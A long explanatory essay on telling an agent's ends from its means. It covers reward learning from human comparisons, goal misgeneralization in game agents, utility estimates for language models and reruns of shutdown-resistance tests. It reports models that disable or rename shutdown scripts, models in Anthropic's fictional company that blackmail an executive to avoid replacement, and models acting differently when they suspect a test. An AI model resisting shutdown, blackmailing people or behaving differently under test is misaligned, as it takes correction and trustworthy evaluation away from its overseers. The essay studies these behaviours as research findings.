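The two final states must also match in every respect she expects to matter later. If she thinks she remembers material for longer when she works it out herself, the evenings end differently for her, and she may choose the three hours as a means to remembering. Van Roy warns more generally that people may divide the world into states differently from the learner's model. A developer could then show her two clips that end on the same screen and wrongly assume the expectations cancel.

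### What the theorem assumes and recovers

Marklund and Van Roy base their model on two axioms:

- Some reward function describes which complete futures the person prefers. A complete future is a course of events that never ends, and she may also compare gambles between such futures.
- The person has some picture of how events will continue. She prefers one stretch to another exactly when she prefers the complete futures that would follow from them according to that picture.

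The picture consists of a policy and beliefs about what acts lead to, and neither has to be correct. From these axioms, Marklund and Van Roy prove that there is a reward function and a value function that together explain all her choices between stretches. They also prove that in any such pair, the reward function correctly describes her preferences between complete futures.

The second part is surprising, because her choices depend on her beliefs. It holds because false beliefs change the value function but can change the reward function only by a constant. In their proof, the reward of each state appears as the amount above or below the long-run average that the person expects. If she is too pessimistic, she expects a lower average, and every reward goes up by the same amount. The three-state world shows this for a person who knows that attempts to leave the waiting state succeed one time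 in a hundred, and for another who believes that only one in a thousand does:

| | Waiting | Means | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Learned from the person who is right | −0.19 | −1.19 | 19.81 |
| Learned from the pessimist | −0.02 | −1.02 | 19.98 |

In every row, the reward for the means is 1 less than the reward for waiting, and the reward for the end is 20 more. An agent that knows the true odds will therefore go round the circuit with any of these reward functions. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change this because this world never ends.

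Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 25-square grid. One knew the walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the calculation recovered nearly the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. That is more than twice as many as Ibarz and colleagues used for an Atari game.

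The researchers had made the task harder by leaving out pairs of clips that ended on the same square. In another test, they magnified the simulated person's expectations, which slowed learning considerably. Learning sped up again when they used only pairs with the same ending. The simulated people chose exactly according to the model, so the experiment shows that the calculation works but not that real people choose this way.

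The model also depends on several assumptions about the person. She has to choose the clip she prefers in more than half of the comparisons, so the model would still infer the wrong rewards for the student who always picks what she likes least. Her rewards have to depend on things the learner can observe. She also has to see everything relevant in a clip, or the system may learn to produce behaviour that only looks good.

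She has to expect the effects of any stretch of behaviour to fade eventually. A student who believes failing this exam would ruin the rest of her life doesn't meet that condition.

Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens when people judge by one score but the learner assumes they use another. In the following table, "yes" means that, with unlimited data, the learned reward ranks policies as the person would. In the two rows for advantage, the learner also knows how the world works, and "yes" applies only to that world.

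| How the person judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is at least as good as the other models in every row. It reduces to the partial return when the person expects nothing, so a learner that allows for expectations when there are none only learns somewhat more slowly. But it fails if the person judges the quality of decisions and has false beliefs, because her mistake then affects the score of every act, not just the value of the final state. The van experiment is some evidence that people do judge decisions, although Knox and colleagues did not compare the two models in the main part of that study.

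### Comparing the answers of language models

Developers of language models have also used comparisons, usually asking people which of two replies to the same message is better. Knox and colleagues point out that in the best-known examples up to 2022, each stretch was a single step, consisting of one whole reply. If people prefer a reply partly because of what they expect it to lead to, its learned reward will include that expectation, as in the single-step comparisons above.

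This does no harm when the conversation ends with the reply, because the system has no later steps in which to collect more reward. It could matter in a long task. Someone may prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question because she expects it to lead to a better answer. If the system gets a reward for each such question, it may earn the most by asking more of them and delaying the answer, much as the AI therapist delays the cure.

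Van Roy, in his notes of December 2025, still lists the confusion of means and ends among the problems of learning from choices. He says this method has played an important role in modern AI products. A developer could test for the confusion by showing people two conversations that end with the same finished program, one with several questions along the way and one with none. If people don't prefer the conversation with questions, they wanted the questions only as a means to the program.

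## Tests on trained AI agents

An observer can run experiments on an AI system that nobody could run on a student. They can restart the system a thousand times from the same point, change one sentence of its instructions and record what happens inside it. Unless someone gives it a memory, the system carries nothing from one trial to the next, so earlier tests can't change its goals. Its developers also know which reward they used to train it, but an agent may end up pursuing something else, including something that was only a means to that reward.

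### Keys that open nothing

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game set in a maze containing keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it reaches, and each key opens one chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward, so keys are useful only for opening chests.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The agent could use every key it found, so collecting keys was always useful. Langosco and colleagues then put the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, which gained it nothing and delayed the reward.

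*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version of the game with more extreme numbers. They show why the training mazes could not reveal the problem:

| Maze | Chests the agent can open | Keys it needs | Keys available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 3 | 10 |

In the maze with three keys, an agent that values only chests and one that also values keys for their own sake will both collect every key. In the maze with ten keys, the first agent has no use for a fourth key, but the second has a reason to collect all ten.

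The trained agent may have come to value keys as an end, or it may have been acting on an outdated estimate of how useful they are. Unlike the student who relied on stored values, the agent was no longer learning, so its estimate could not fall however many keys proved useless. Letting it learn again wouldn't show which explanation was right, because further training changes the whole network. If the agent then ignored spare keys, it might have corrected its estimate or stopped valuing keys as an end.

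The agent seems to have learned something closer to a habit of heading for anything that looked like a key. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a game trying to reach them. Wanting to own keys doesn't explain this, because the agent already owned these.

Langosco and colleagues claim only that the agent behaves as if its goal were to collect keys while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it may have learned this goal because keys appear more often than chances to open chests, which makes them easier to learn from.

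More varied training can prevent such mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Each shield destroys one monster, so shields become useless once the monsters are gone. Agents trained on games of 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on games of 200 steps. Agents trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on games of 200 steps. They had sometimes seen a world without monsters, so their training included situations in which shields had no instrumental value.

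### Do language models value means for their results?

Researchers can ask a language model which of two situations it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They tested 23 models, asked for one-letter answers and repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order. From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ. A model then prefers x to y with probability

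Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

The function Φ maps 0 to 50%, 1 to 84% and 2 to 98%, so it plays much the same role as the Boltzmann-rational rule.

A utility estimated in this way is closer to value than to reward, because a model may rank an outcome highly for what it leads to. To find out whether models value some situations as means, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible results. If a model values a starting situation only for its results, that situation's utility should equal the average of the results' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

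Suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and coasting does so 20% of the time. If the model's utility is 2 for being promoted and −1 for not being promoted, hard work should score 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1, and coasting should score 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.4. If the model gives hard work 1.6 instead, the chance of promotion doesn't explain the extra 0.5. The model might value hard work for its own sake, or expect it to lead to something the scenario leaves out, such as skill.

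The researchers measured how far each model's utilities differed from the best-fitting pattern of this kind. The difference was much smaller in more capable models, which ranked the situations roughly as an agent would if it cared only about what they led to.

Mazeika and colleagues found a much larger mismatch when they used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. They take this as further evidence that models value some outcomes as means. The result does show that a good fit isn't automatic. But a model that valued hard work only as a means to promotion should stop preferring it once the model accepted that hard work reduced its chances. If the model accepted this and kept its preference, that would count against their interpretation. If it still assumed the usual probabilities, the result would show only that its preferences match those probabilities.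 It could have acquired such preferences from text in which people praise hard work, without working out any consequences.

### What models say and what they choose

The model also gives up nothing by stating these preferences. In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. This makes it less likely that the utilities are an artifact of the one-letter answer format, but the test only compares stated answers with each other and doesn't show whether the models would act on them.

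A model's direct answers can also conflict with the pattern in its choices. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but according to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Someone who only interviewed GPT-4o could miss both results. But the choices don't show whether it valued its own wellbeing as an end or because it expected that wellbeing to help it do more good.

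Asking a model for its reasons is even less reliable than asking a student. In *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, Altman (2026) points out that a system trained to express concern about its own welfare would sound the same as one that really had that concern. He cites work by Berg and colleagues in which prompting models from three families to attend to themselves reliably led them to report experiences. If a change of prompt can produce such reports, an observer should hesitate to treat them as evidence of a lasting end.

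### Reruns of a shutdown test

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials of 13 language models by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. To complete a simple task, several models sometimes disabled a mechanism meant to shut them down. A model might do this because it wants to survive for its own sake, because it has to keep running to finish the task, or because it has misunderstood what the user wants.

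Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports an attempt to separate these explanations. The researchers gave the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems. The model had to run a command to get each problem, then submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, it received a problem and a warning that running the command again would shut it down. If it followed its instructions and ran the command again, it could never submit its answers.

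The researchers then varied the instructions and the timing, with 1,000 runs of each version. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to run the command:

| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Warned in advance that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
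| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

Many of the actions that counted as non-compliance were fairly harmless, such as submitting answers early, saving results or reading the shutdown script, so the 7% does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Some attempts were more serious. In the version with the advance warning, for example, the model sometimes tried to rename the script or stop it from running.

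Google DeepMind also tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on the last three versions, with 500 runs each, and both complied every time. The true failure rate could still be about 0.3% after 1,000 runs with no failures, and about 0.6% after 500.

### Which explanation the results favour

The results fit the three explanations to different degrees:

| Result | Survival as an end | Survival as a means to the task | Misread instruction |
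|---|---|---|---|
| Resists in the middle of the task | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Complies when shutdown takes precedence | Only if it cares more about obeying | Only if it cares more about obeying than finishing | Fits |
| Complies even when it will be wiped | Only if it cares more about obeying | Only if it cares more about obeying than finishing | Fits |
| Complies once the task is done | Only if it cares more about obeying | Fits | Fits |

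The last row matters most for telling means from ends. Once the model has submitted its answers, it no longer needs to keep running to finish the task. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would still have the same reason to resist, so its compliance suggests that survival was not a strong end in this setting.

The model may still have a weak desire to survive. It had also been told to shut down, and if it cares a little about surviving but a great deal about obeying, it will comply in every version that makes the instruction clear. Google DeepMind accepts this and concludes that the setting is too noisy to measure a mild preference. One way to look for such a preference would be to let the model finish its work, tell it that the user doesn't mind whether it shuts down or stays on, and then let it choose.

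Clearer instructions are less useful for telling whether a model kept running as a means of completing its task or because it misunderstood the user. They make the user's wishes clearer, but they also give the model a stronger reason to abandon the task. Gemini's written reasoning supports the first explanation. Whenever it failed to comply in the version with an advance warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress.

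The model's reasoning also contained signs of misunderstanding. In the original version, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it didn't comply (roughly 310 out of 930). With the advance warning, it did so in 89% of such runs (roughly 140 out of 160). The warning therefore reduced the number of non-compliant runs in which the model suspected a puzzle, but most of the remaining non-compliant runs involved this suspicion. In some runs, the model stopped issuing commands altogether because it took this to be the way to accept the shutdown, which the strict rule also counted as non-compliance.

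Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a version of the test with an explicit instruction that allowing the shutdown should take priority over any other instruction. Resistance became less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models still sometimes resisted. Although it is hard to call that instruction ambiguous, a model could still think the situation was a puzzle, or it could understand the instruction and give too much weight to finishing the task.

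Palisade's wording also worked less well than Google DeepMind's when Google DeepMind tried it in its own setting. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put general rules, than when it was in the user's message. A desire to survive gives no reason to expect this difference, which suggests that much of the variation comes from how models handle instructions.

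### Replies to the reruns

One reader replied to Google DeepMind that obeying a clear instruction doesn't show that a model lacks the reasoning people worry about. The model may recognise that staying on would help it finish its task, but give more weight to the instruction. On this view, the experiment showed how to override one harmful means in one setting. A model might still choose other harmful means that nobody thought to forbid, and developers can't list them all.

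Another participant distinguished two kinds of self-preservation. A model may resist shutdown because it couldn't finish its current task, or because training gave it a general tendency to preserve itself, whatever its task. The participant thought that following instructions and trying to finish the current task explained all the results, so the experiment was no longer evidence of a general tendency.

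The first reader thought a model could be dangerous without a general tendency. It could work out in every new conversation that staying on was useful, and resist shutdown each time, without valuing survival for its own sake. The disagreement was then about whether people can reliably set a model's goals and limits through instructions. If so, they can tell it to put accepting shutdown above finishing its task, but otherwise a model that seeks survival only as a means could cause much of the same harm as one that seeks it as an end. Both sides could accept that the tested models didn't show survival as an end.

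Readers also disagreed about how strange the models' behaviour was. One compared the advance warning to telling someone in a maths quiz to let go of the pen if anyone tried to take it, after which few people would hide the pen. A defender of the reruns thought an escape room was a better comparison. A player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it safely. The maths problems were easy and the shutdown message was dramatic, so a model could reasonably suspect that the real puzzle was how to avoid being shut down.

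An experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives more support to the idea that AI agents value survival as an end. In a fictional company, models learned that a newer system would replace them and had a chance to blackmail an executive. Most did so even when they had no explicit goal and the new system shared their goals.

Telling a model that its replacement has the same goals removes an instrumental reason to resist only if the model believes it. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim. Others simply stated that self-preservation was important, or invented rules that allowed it. Anthropic suspected that a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the scenario all contributed. Researchers could test the last two explanations by letting the model check the replacement's work before deciding whether to resist.

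### When the agent suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested can mislead an observer in either direction. It may resist because it thinks the puzzle is to get around the shutdown, which makes it look as if it wants to survive, or it may comply because it doesn't believe anyone will really wipe it. Google DeepMind considers it plausible that models recognise the setting as contrived. This weakens the result from the version that includes a threat of replacement, because a threat the model doesn't believe gives it no reason to resist.

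The figures of 33% and 89% cover only runs in which the model didn't comply, so they don't measure how often it suspected a test and complied anyway. An observer would need the same count for compliant runs, and ideally would compare how often the model complies when it suspects a test and when it doesn't.

These interpretations depend on reasoning that people can read. The researchers learned that the model suspected a puzzle because the model wrote this down. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to classify the reasoning and had people check a sample. If a model doesn't write down its suspicion, or reasons in a form nobody can follow, the same refusal could come from a desire to survive, a wish to finish the task or a belief that the shutdown is a game. Observers would then have to rely on changing the situation and seeing how the model responds, without being able to check how it interpreted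 the change.

### Looking inside an agent

Looking inside an agent doesn't always reveal a single goal. Langosco and colleagues examined the agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its actor chose its moves, and its critic estimated how much reward was still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference.

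The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so if the actor had shared the critic's goal, the agent would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it carried on through the wall in all 114 cases. Moving the coin had left open whether the agent was heading right or heading for the end of the level, and this result shows that it was heading right. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

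Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an outcome's utility from a language model's internal activity as it read a description of the outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as utilities estimated from the choices themselves. The models therefore contain information about their own rankings. But an outcome may have a high utility because of what it leads to, so a probe trained on these utilities doesn't separate ends from means. A researcher would also have to check whether the predicted utility changes when the model learns that the outcome no longer leads to anything else.

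### Objections to measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure an agent's goals objectively, either from its behaviour or from its internal workings. They discuss a behavioural measure by MacDermott and colleagues, in which an agent pursues a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it does. A mouse that heads straight for cheese scores higher than one that wanders at random.

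In a maze without cheese, all routes are equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so the measure cannot distinguish searching from wandering. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, which avoids an absurd result. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every behaviour in the maze then scores zero, and that this doesn't show the mouse has no interest in cheese. Similarly, the student can't affect her exam result on the evening after the exam, so a score of zero then wouldn't show whether she had wanted to pass.

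They also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. This ambiguity is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to give an agent one final description, but less so for an observer with a particular question. An observer can compare wanting cheese with wanting to stop being hungry without listing every possible goal, because the two predict different behaviour in a mouse that has just eaten its fill of something else.

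Other agents complicate matters further. If one mouse watches another move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move may then depend on what it thinks the other thinks. The calculations quickly become too large, which limits formal measures to simple cases.

To test internal measures, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough data, the classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

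The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because its networks sorted data points and didn't act in a world, so their "goals" were simply the tasks they had learned. Two networks can also compute the same thing with different weights, which makes goals especially hard to identify from raw weights. The probes in *Utility Engineering* instead used the internal activity of one model at a time, and did predict that model's preferences. An observer may therefore be able to learn about a particular agent from its internal activity, even if the same method doesn't work on other agents.

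Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a reasonable warning against treating a score as a direct measure of what the agent wants, but comparing how well two models fit can still be useful. In a maze full of spare keys, a model in which the trained agent wants both keys and chests predicts its behaviour better than one in which it wants only chests, and a developer could act on that difference.

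### A proposed score for self-preservation

Altman proposes a way to tell agents that value survival for its own sake from agents that value it as a means. He tested it on simple programs moving around a 10-by-10 grid. Some tried only to stay alive, while others tried to earn a reward and had to survive to do so. A separate network encoded each agent's path as activity in eight hidden units. He predicted that the two halves of this network would be more strongly linked for agents that valued survival for its own sake, and measured the link with a quantity called entanglement entropy.

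Altman, the paper's only author, reports 100% accuracy with 30 paths for each type of agent. But the method wrongly flagged 40% of the paths in a control group of agents with highly varied behaviour, and between 40% and 75% of the paths of agents designed to imitate the survival-seekers. It also failed when applied to a different simple world without retraining. Altman accepts that these failures rule out practical use for now.

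The formula raises a more basic problem. The energy he gives for the hidden units is

H(v) = −Σ_j a_j(v)h_j − Γ Σ_j σ_j^x.

Here v describes part of the path, h_j is the state of unit j, a_j(v) is the unit's input, σ_j^x is a term that lets the unit flip, and Γ is a constant. Each term involves only one unit. The probabilities in this kind of network depend on the exponential of the energy, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so for any given input the units are independent, and so are the two halves of the network.

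The "entanglement entropy" of one half is then the sum of the separate uncertainties of its four units. With the paper's settings, a unit that receives no input contributes about 0.58, and one with an input of 1 contributes about 0.32. A high score means the path pushes the units only weakly. Unless the program includes a link between units that the formula omits, the score can't measure how strongly the two halves are linked. The gap between the two types of agent may be real, but it needs another explanation, such as a difference in where they spent their time.

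The method also can't do what Altman wants in the hardest case, when two agents behave identically for different reasons. Its input is the agent's path, including position, actions and rewards, so the same network will give a survival-seeker and a reward-seeker the same score if they leave the same record. The hidden units belong to this network rather than to the agent, so examining them reveals nothing about the agent beyond what its behaviour shows.

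## Predicting actions from known values

Suppose an observer knows that the student wants to pass her exam, gets nothing from studying itself, and has no other wish that matters tonight. The observer still can't be sure what she will do, because people with the same ends may plan differently.

Say that passing is worth 10 to her and comes in five days. Studying tonight costs her 3 in effort, and she will pass only if she does it. Four students could have exactly these ends:

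- An exponential discounter multiplies the worth of anything by 0.9 for each day she has to wait. The pass is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, which is more than 3, so she studies.
- A Boltzmann-rational student discounts in the same way but makes random errors. Studying is better by 2.9. If her sensitivity to such differences is 1, she studies with probability 1/(1 + e^−2.9), or about 0.95.
- A hyperbolic discounter divides the worth of anything by 1 plus the delay in days. The pass is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, so she doesn't study.
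- A student with a habit opens her books after dinner without comparing anything.

| Planner | Tonight | If the college cancels the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Studies | Doesn't study |
| Boltzmann-rational | Studies, 95% | Studies, 5% |
| Hyperbolic | Doesn't study | Doesn't study |
| Habit | Studies | Studies |

Ten days before the evening, the hyperbolic student planned to study. The pass was 15 days away and worth 10/16, or 0.63, to her, while the effort was ten days away and counted for only 3/11, or 0.27. She still planned to study two days before the evening, but changed her mind a day later, when the effort came to 1.5 and the pass to 1.43. An observer who had asked about her plans early on would have got a sincere answer that wrongly predicted what she did.

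The Boltzmann-rational student's small errors add up. She has only about a one in three chance of studying on all of 20 evenings like this one. Her sensitivity also matters as much as her ends do for predicting her actions. If it were 0.1 instead of 1, she would study with probability 0.57, and knowing what she wants would hardly help the observer predict her choice.

The planner matters less when the stakes are very high or very low. The exponential student studies whenever the pass is worth more than about 5.1 to her, and the hyperbolic student whenever it is worth more than 18. Both therefore study if it is worth 50, and neither does if it is worth 2. An observer who knows roughly how much a student wants to pass can sometimes predict her choice without knowing how she discounts, though the student with the habit acts the same way whatever the stakes.

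### Agents that expect to change their minds

A hyperbolic student who sees the reversal coming may act to prevent it. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, notes that people pay to remove their own options, for example by hiring a trainer to force them out of bed at six in the morning. Ten days ahead, the student's plan is worth 0.63 − 0.27, or about 0.35, to her, so she would pay up to that much to have a friend make her go to the library that night. Neither the exponential student, who will go anyway, nor a hyperbolic student who expects to follow her plan would pay anything. To predict whether a hyperbolic student will pay, the observer has to know what she expects her future self to do.

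Peysakhovich models such conflicts with two systems that have different ends. A fast, automatic system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0. Because the person is on a diet, a slower, deliberate system values the smoothie at 1 and the donut at −1. The deliberate system makes the choice, but overriding the automatic one subtracts ψ (psi) from the value of the option chosen. The smoothie is then worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the person takes the smoothie if ψ is below 2.

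When the person chooses today what to eat tomorrow, the limit rises, because the automatic system discounts the future more steeply. If the automatic system values tomorrow's food at 0.6 of today's and the deliberate system values it at 0.99, the limit is 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 will order the smoothie for tomorrow but eat the donut today.

In a simulated grid with both foods, agents of this kind took a detour around the donut to reach the smoothie, because the donut would have been harder to resist up close. Agents that started near the donut ate it. A forecaster who knew only that the agent was on a diet would wrongly predict the shortest path in the first case and no donut in the second. The forecaster also needs to know the automatic system's preferences, although Peysakhovich assumes that only the deliberate system's preferences count as what is good for the person.

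### Ninety-nine dull days

In practice, a forecaster isn't certain of an agent's ends and has to choose between explanations, often by how well each fits past behaviour. In the earlier example, a student studies for 99 days and takes an exam on day 100. The explanation that she enjoys the dull task of studying is right about 99 of the 100 days, so an explanation based on her real goal fits worse if it is wrong about any two days.

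Suppose someone then shows her a shortcut that reaches the goal in an afternoon. The account with the better record predicts she will carry on with the dull task, but she takes the shortcut, as the other account predicts.

Past accuracy favours the wrong account because it counts every day equally, and the two accounts make the same prediction for nearly every day. The enjoyment account is wrong only on day 100, while the other account can lose points on any day through small errors about planning. A longer wait makes this worse. With 999 dull days before the goal, the enjoyment account is right 99.9% of the time.

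Scoring the probabilities instead of counting correct predictions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the enjoyment account assigns a 99% chance to the dull task every day, and so a 1% chance to what she does on day 100. Under the usual logarithmic score, it does as well over the whole period as an account that assigns 94.6% to what she actually does each day. An account that used the Boltzmann-rational student's 94.8% for her would score only slightly higher.

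A forecaster's records may leave out the decisive day. A website's logs might show a student reading course notes most evenings, but probably not sitting the exam or starting the job it got her. Many data sets also follow a large number of people, each too briefly to show a plan being carried out.

A real student leaves more clues than this example allows. If she works through past papers, skips chapters that won't come up and speeds up as the exam approaches, an account that includes the exam will predict these details better than one that includes only enjoyment. An observer who can record such details should use them. But a model that describes the mechanism correctly doesn't always predict better. Linguists have good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet for a long time the models that best predicted the next word treated text as a plain sequence, and models with built-in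 trees did worse. The trees made a difference mainly in sentences too rare to affect the average score.

A forecaster can reduce the problem by giving more weight to the predictions that depend most on the agent's ends. A prediction about what the student will do when a friend offers her a summary of the whole course should count for more than one about an ordinary day.

### What a perfect planner's record rules out

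Uncertainty about an agent's actions remains even when the agent makes no mistakes and the observer knows what it wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated the extent of this uncertainty in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent has an internal model of what causes what and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer knows the agent's utility function, has seen what follows from every decision in that environment, and must predict what the agent will do in a new one.

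Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the data, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure, and the outcomes are as follows:

| Patients | Good outcome with treatment 0 | Good outcome with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The 40% with this blood pressure | 20% of all patients | 40% of all patients |
| The other 60% | 20% of all patients | 20% of all patients |

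Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone the blood pressure that only 40% had before. Predicting that it will still prescribe treatment 1 may not be safe, even though treatment 1 is at least as good in both blood pressure groups. Blood pressure may be only a sign of some deeper difference between patients, and nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once a drug has changed their blood pressure.

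The AI might believe that treatment 1 would help none of that 60% and treatment 0 would help all of them. It would then expect success rates of 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0, a difference of −0.4. If it believed the reverse, it would expect 100% and 20%, a difference of 0.8. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues call this difference the preference gap. An observer can rule out a decision when some alternative has a positive gap over it under every internal model that fits the data. If a share *p* of patients already had the new blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the lowest possible gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 would be 1.5*p* − 1. When *p* is 0.4, the lowest gap is again −0.4. When *p* exceeds two thirds, the gap is always positive, so the observer can be sure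 the AI won't choose treatment 0. The forecast is therefore reliable when the new situation resembles one that was already common.

They then relax their assumptions one at a time. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so a lowest gap of −1 means that the observer has learned nothing:

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs about known patients | −0.4 | −0.8 |
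| Beliefs that may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a closely related goal of its own | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI's own goal may be anything | −1 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the AI's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance. In the third, when the measured outcome is good, it is also good by the AI's own standard at least 90% of the time. The fourth row bears most directly on intrinsic value. It shows that a perfect planner with unknown ends is completely unpredictable in the new environment, however long anyone has watched it in the old one.

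An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. The observer can then rule out a decision only if some alternative is certain to be better by more than the smallest difference the agent notices. With *p* at 0.9 in the example above, the gap is at least 0.35, so the observer can rule out the decision if the AI notices differences of 0.3, but not if it only notices differences of 0.4 or more.

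The range narrows if the observer has watched the agent in several environments, or if both the observer and the agent know something about which variables affect which. The limits describe the worst case over every possible internal model, so an observer with good reason to think some models are much more likely than others can predict better than the limits suggest.

Similarly, an observer may know that the student wants to pass and may have watched her prepare for written exams for years. But if the college announces an oral exam, how she prepares will depend on what she believes works for oral exams, and the observer can infer little about that from her past preparation.

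### Learning what the agent believes

An agent's mistakes can reveal some of its beliefs. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) treat a person's poor actions as near-optimal given false beliefs about how the world works. They first observe the person doing tasks with known goals and look for the beliefs about the effects of actions that make the person's choices most probable. They then use those beliefs to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown.

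Watching someone do a single known task is not enough to infer what they believe their actions will do. If they are trying to reach one target, a belief that every action leads straight to it would explain anything they do. The researchers therefore use several tasks, or assume that the person's beliefs are close to the truth.

In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a craft down between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their actions best fit the beliefs of someone playing a slower version of the game. A program then worked out where each player expected an action to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less often. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the game carried out the actions they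 intended, they gave an average of 5.25 with help and 2.75 without it.

The help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which may have made the game easier regardless of what the players believed. But the learned beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did, and that result is more relevant to forecasting.

The method depends on knowing the ends in some tasks. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. They connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate ends from planning. The difficulty is smaller for an observer who already knows what the student wants. If she buys an outdated textbook in order to pass, the observer can infer what she believes about the syllabus and predict that she will also turn down notes on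 the new topics.

### Plans that stop short

The student may have true beliefs and still not think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it uses up a limited budget, carries out the most promising partial plan it has found, and then plans again. Both the budget and the search vary at random.

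One of their test worlds is a maze with doors, three gems and keys that each open one door. An agent that wants the blue gem may use its only key on the nearest door, get closer to the gem and then get stuck, because it needed to collect two other keys first. A perfect planner would never do this, and a Boltzmann-rational agent would do it only by random error. A planner with limited foresight may do it because it is trying to reach the gem. Similarly, a student who plans one evening at a time may read the first three chapters of a textbook carefully and never reach the last five. A forecaster who knows only that she wants to pass would expect her to cover all eight.

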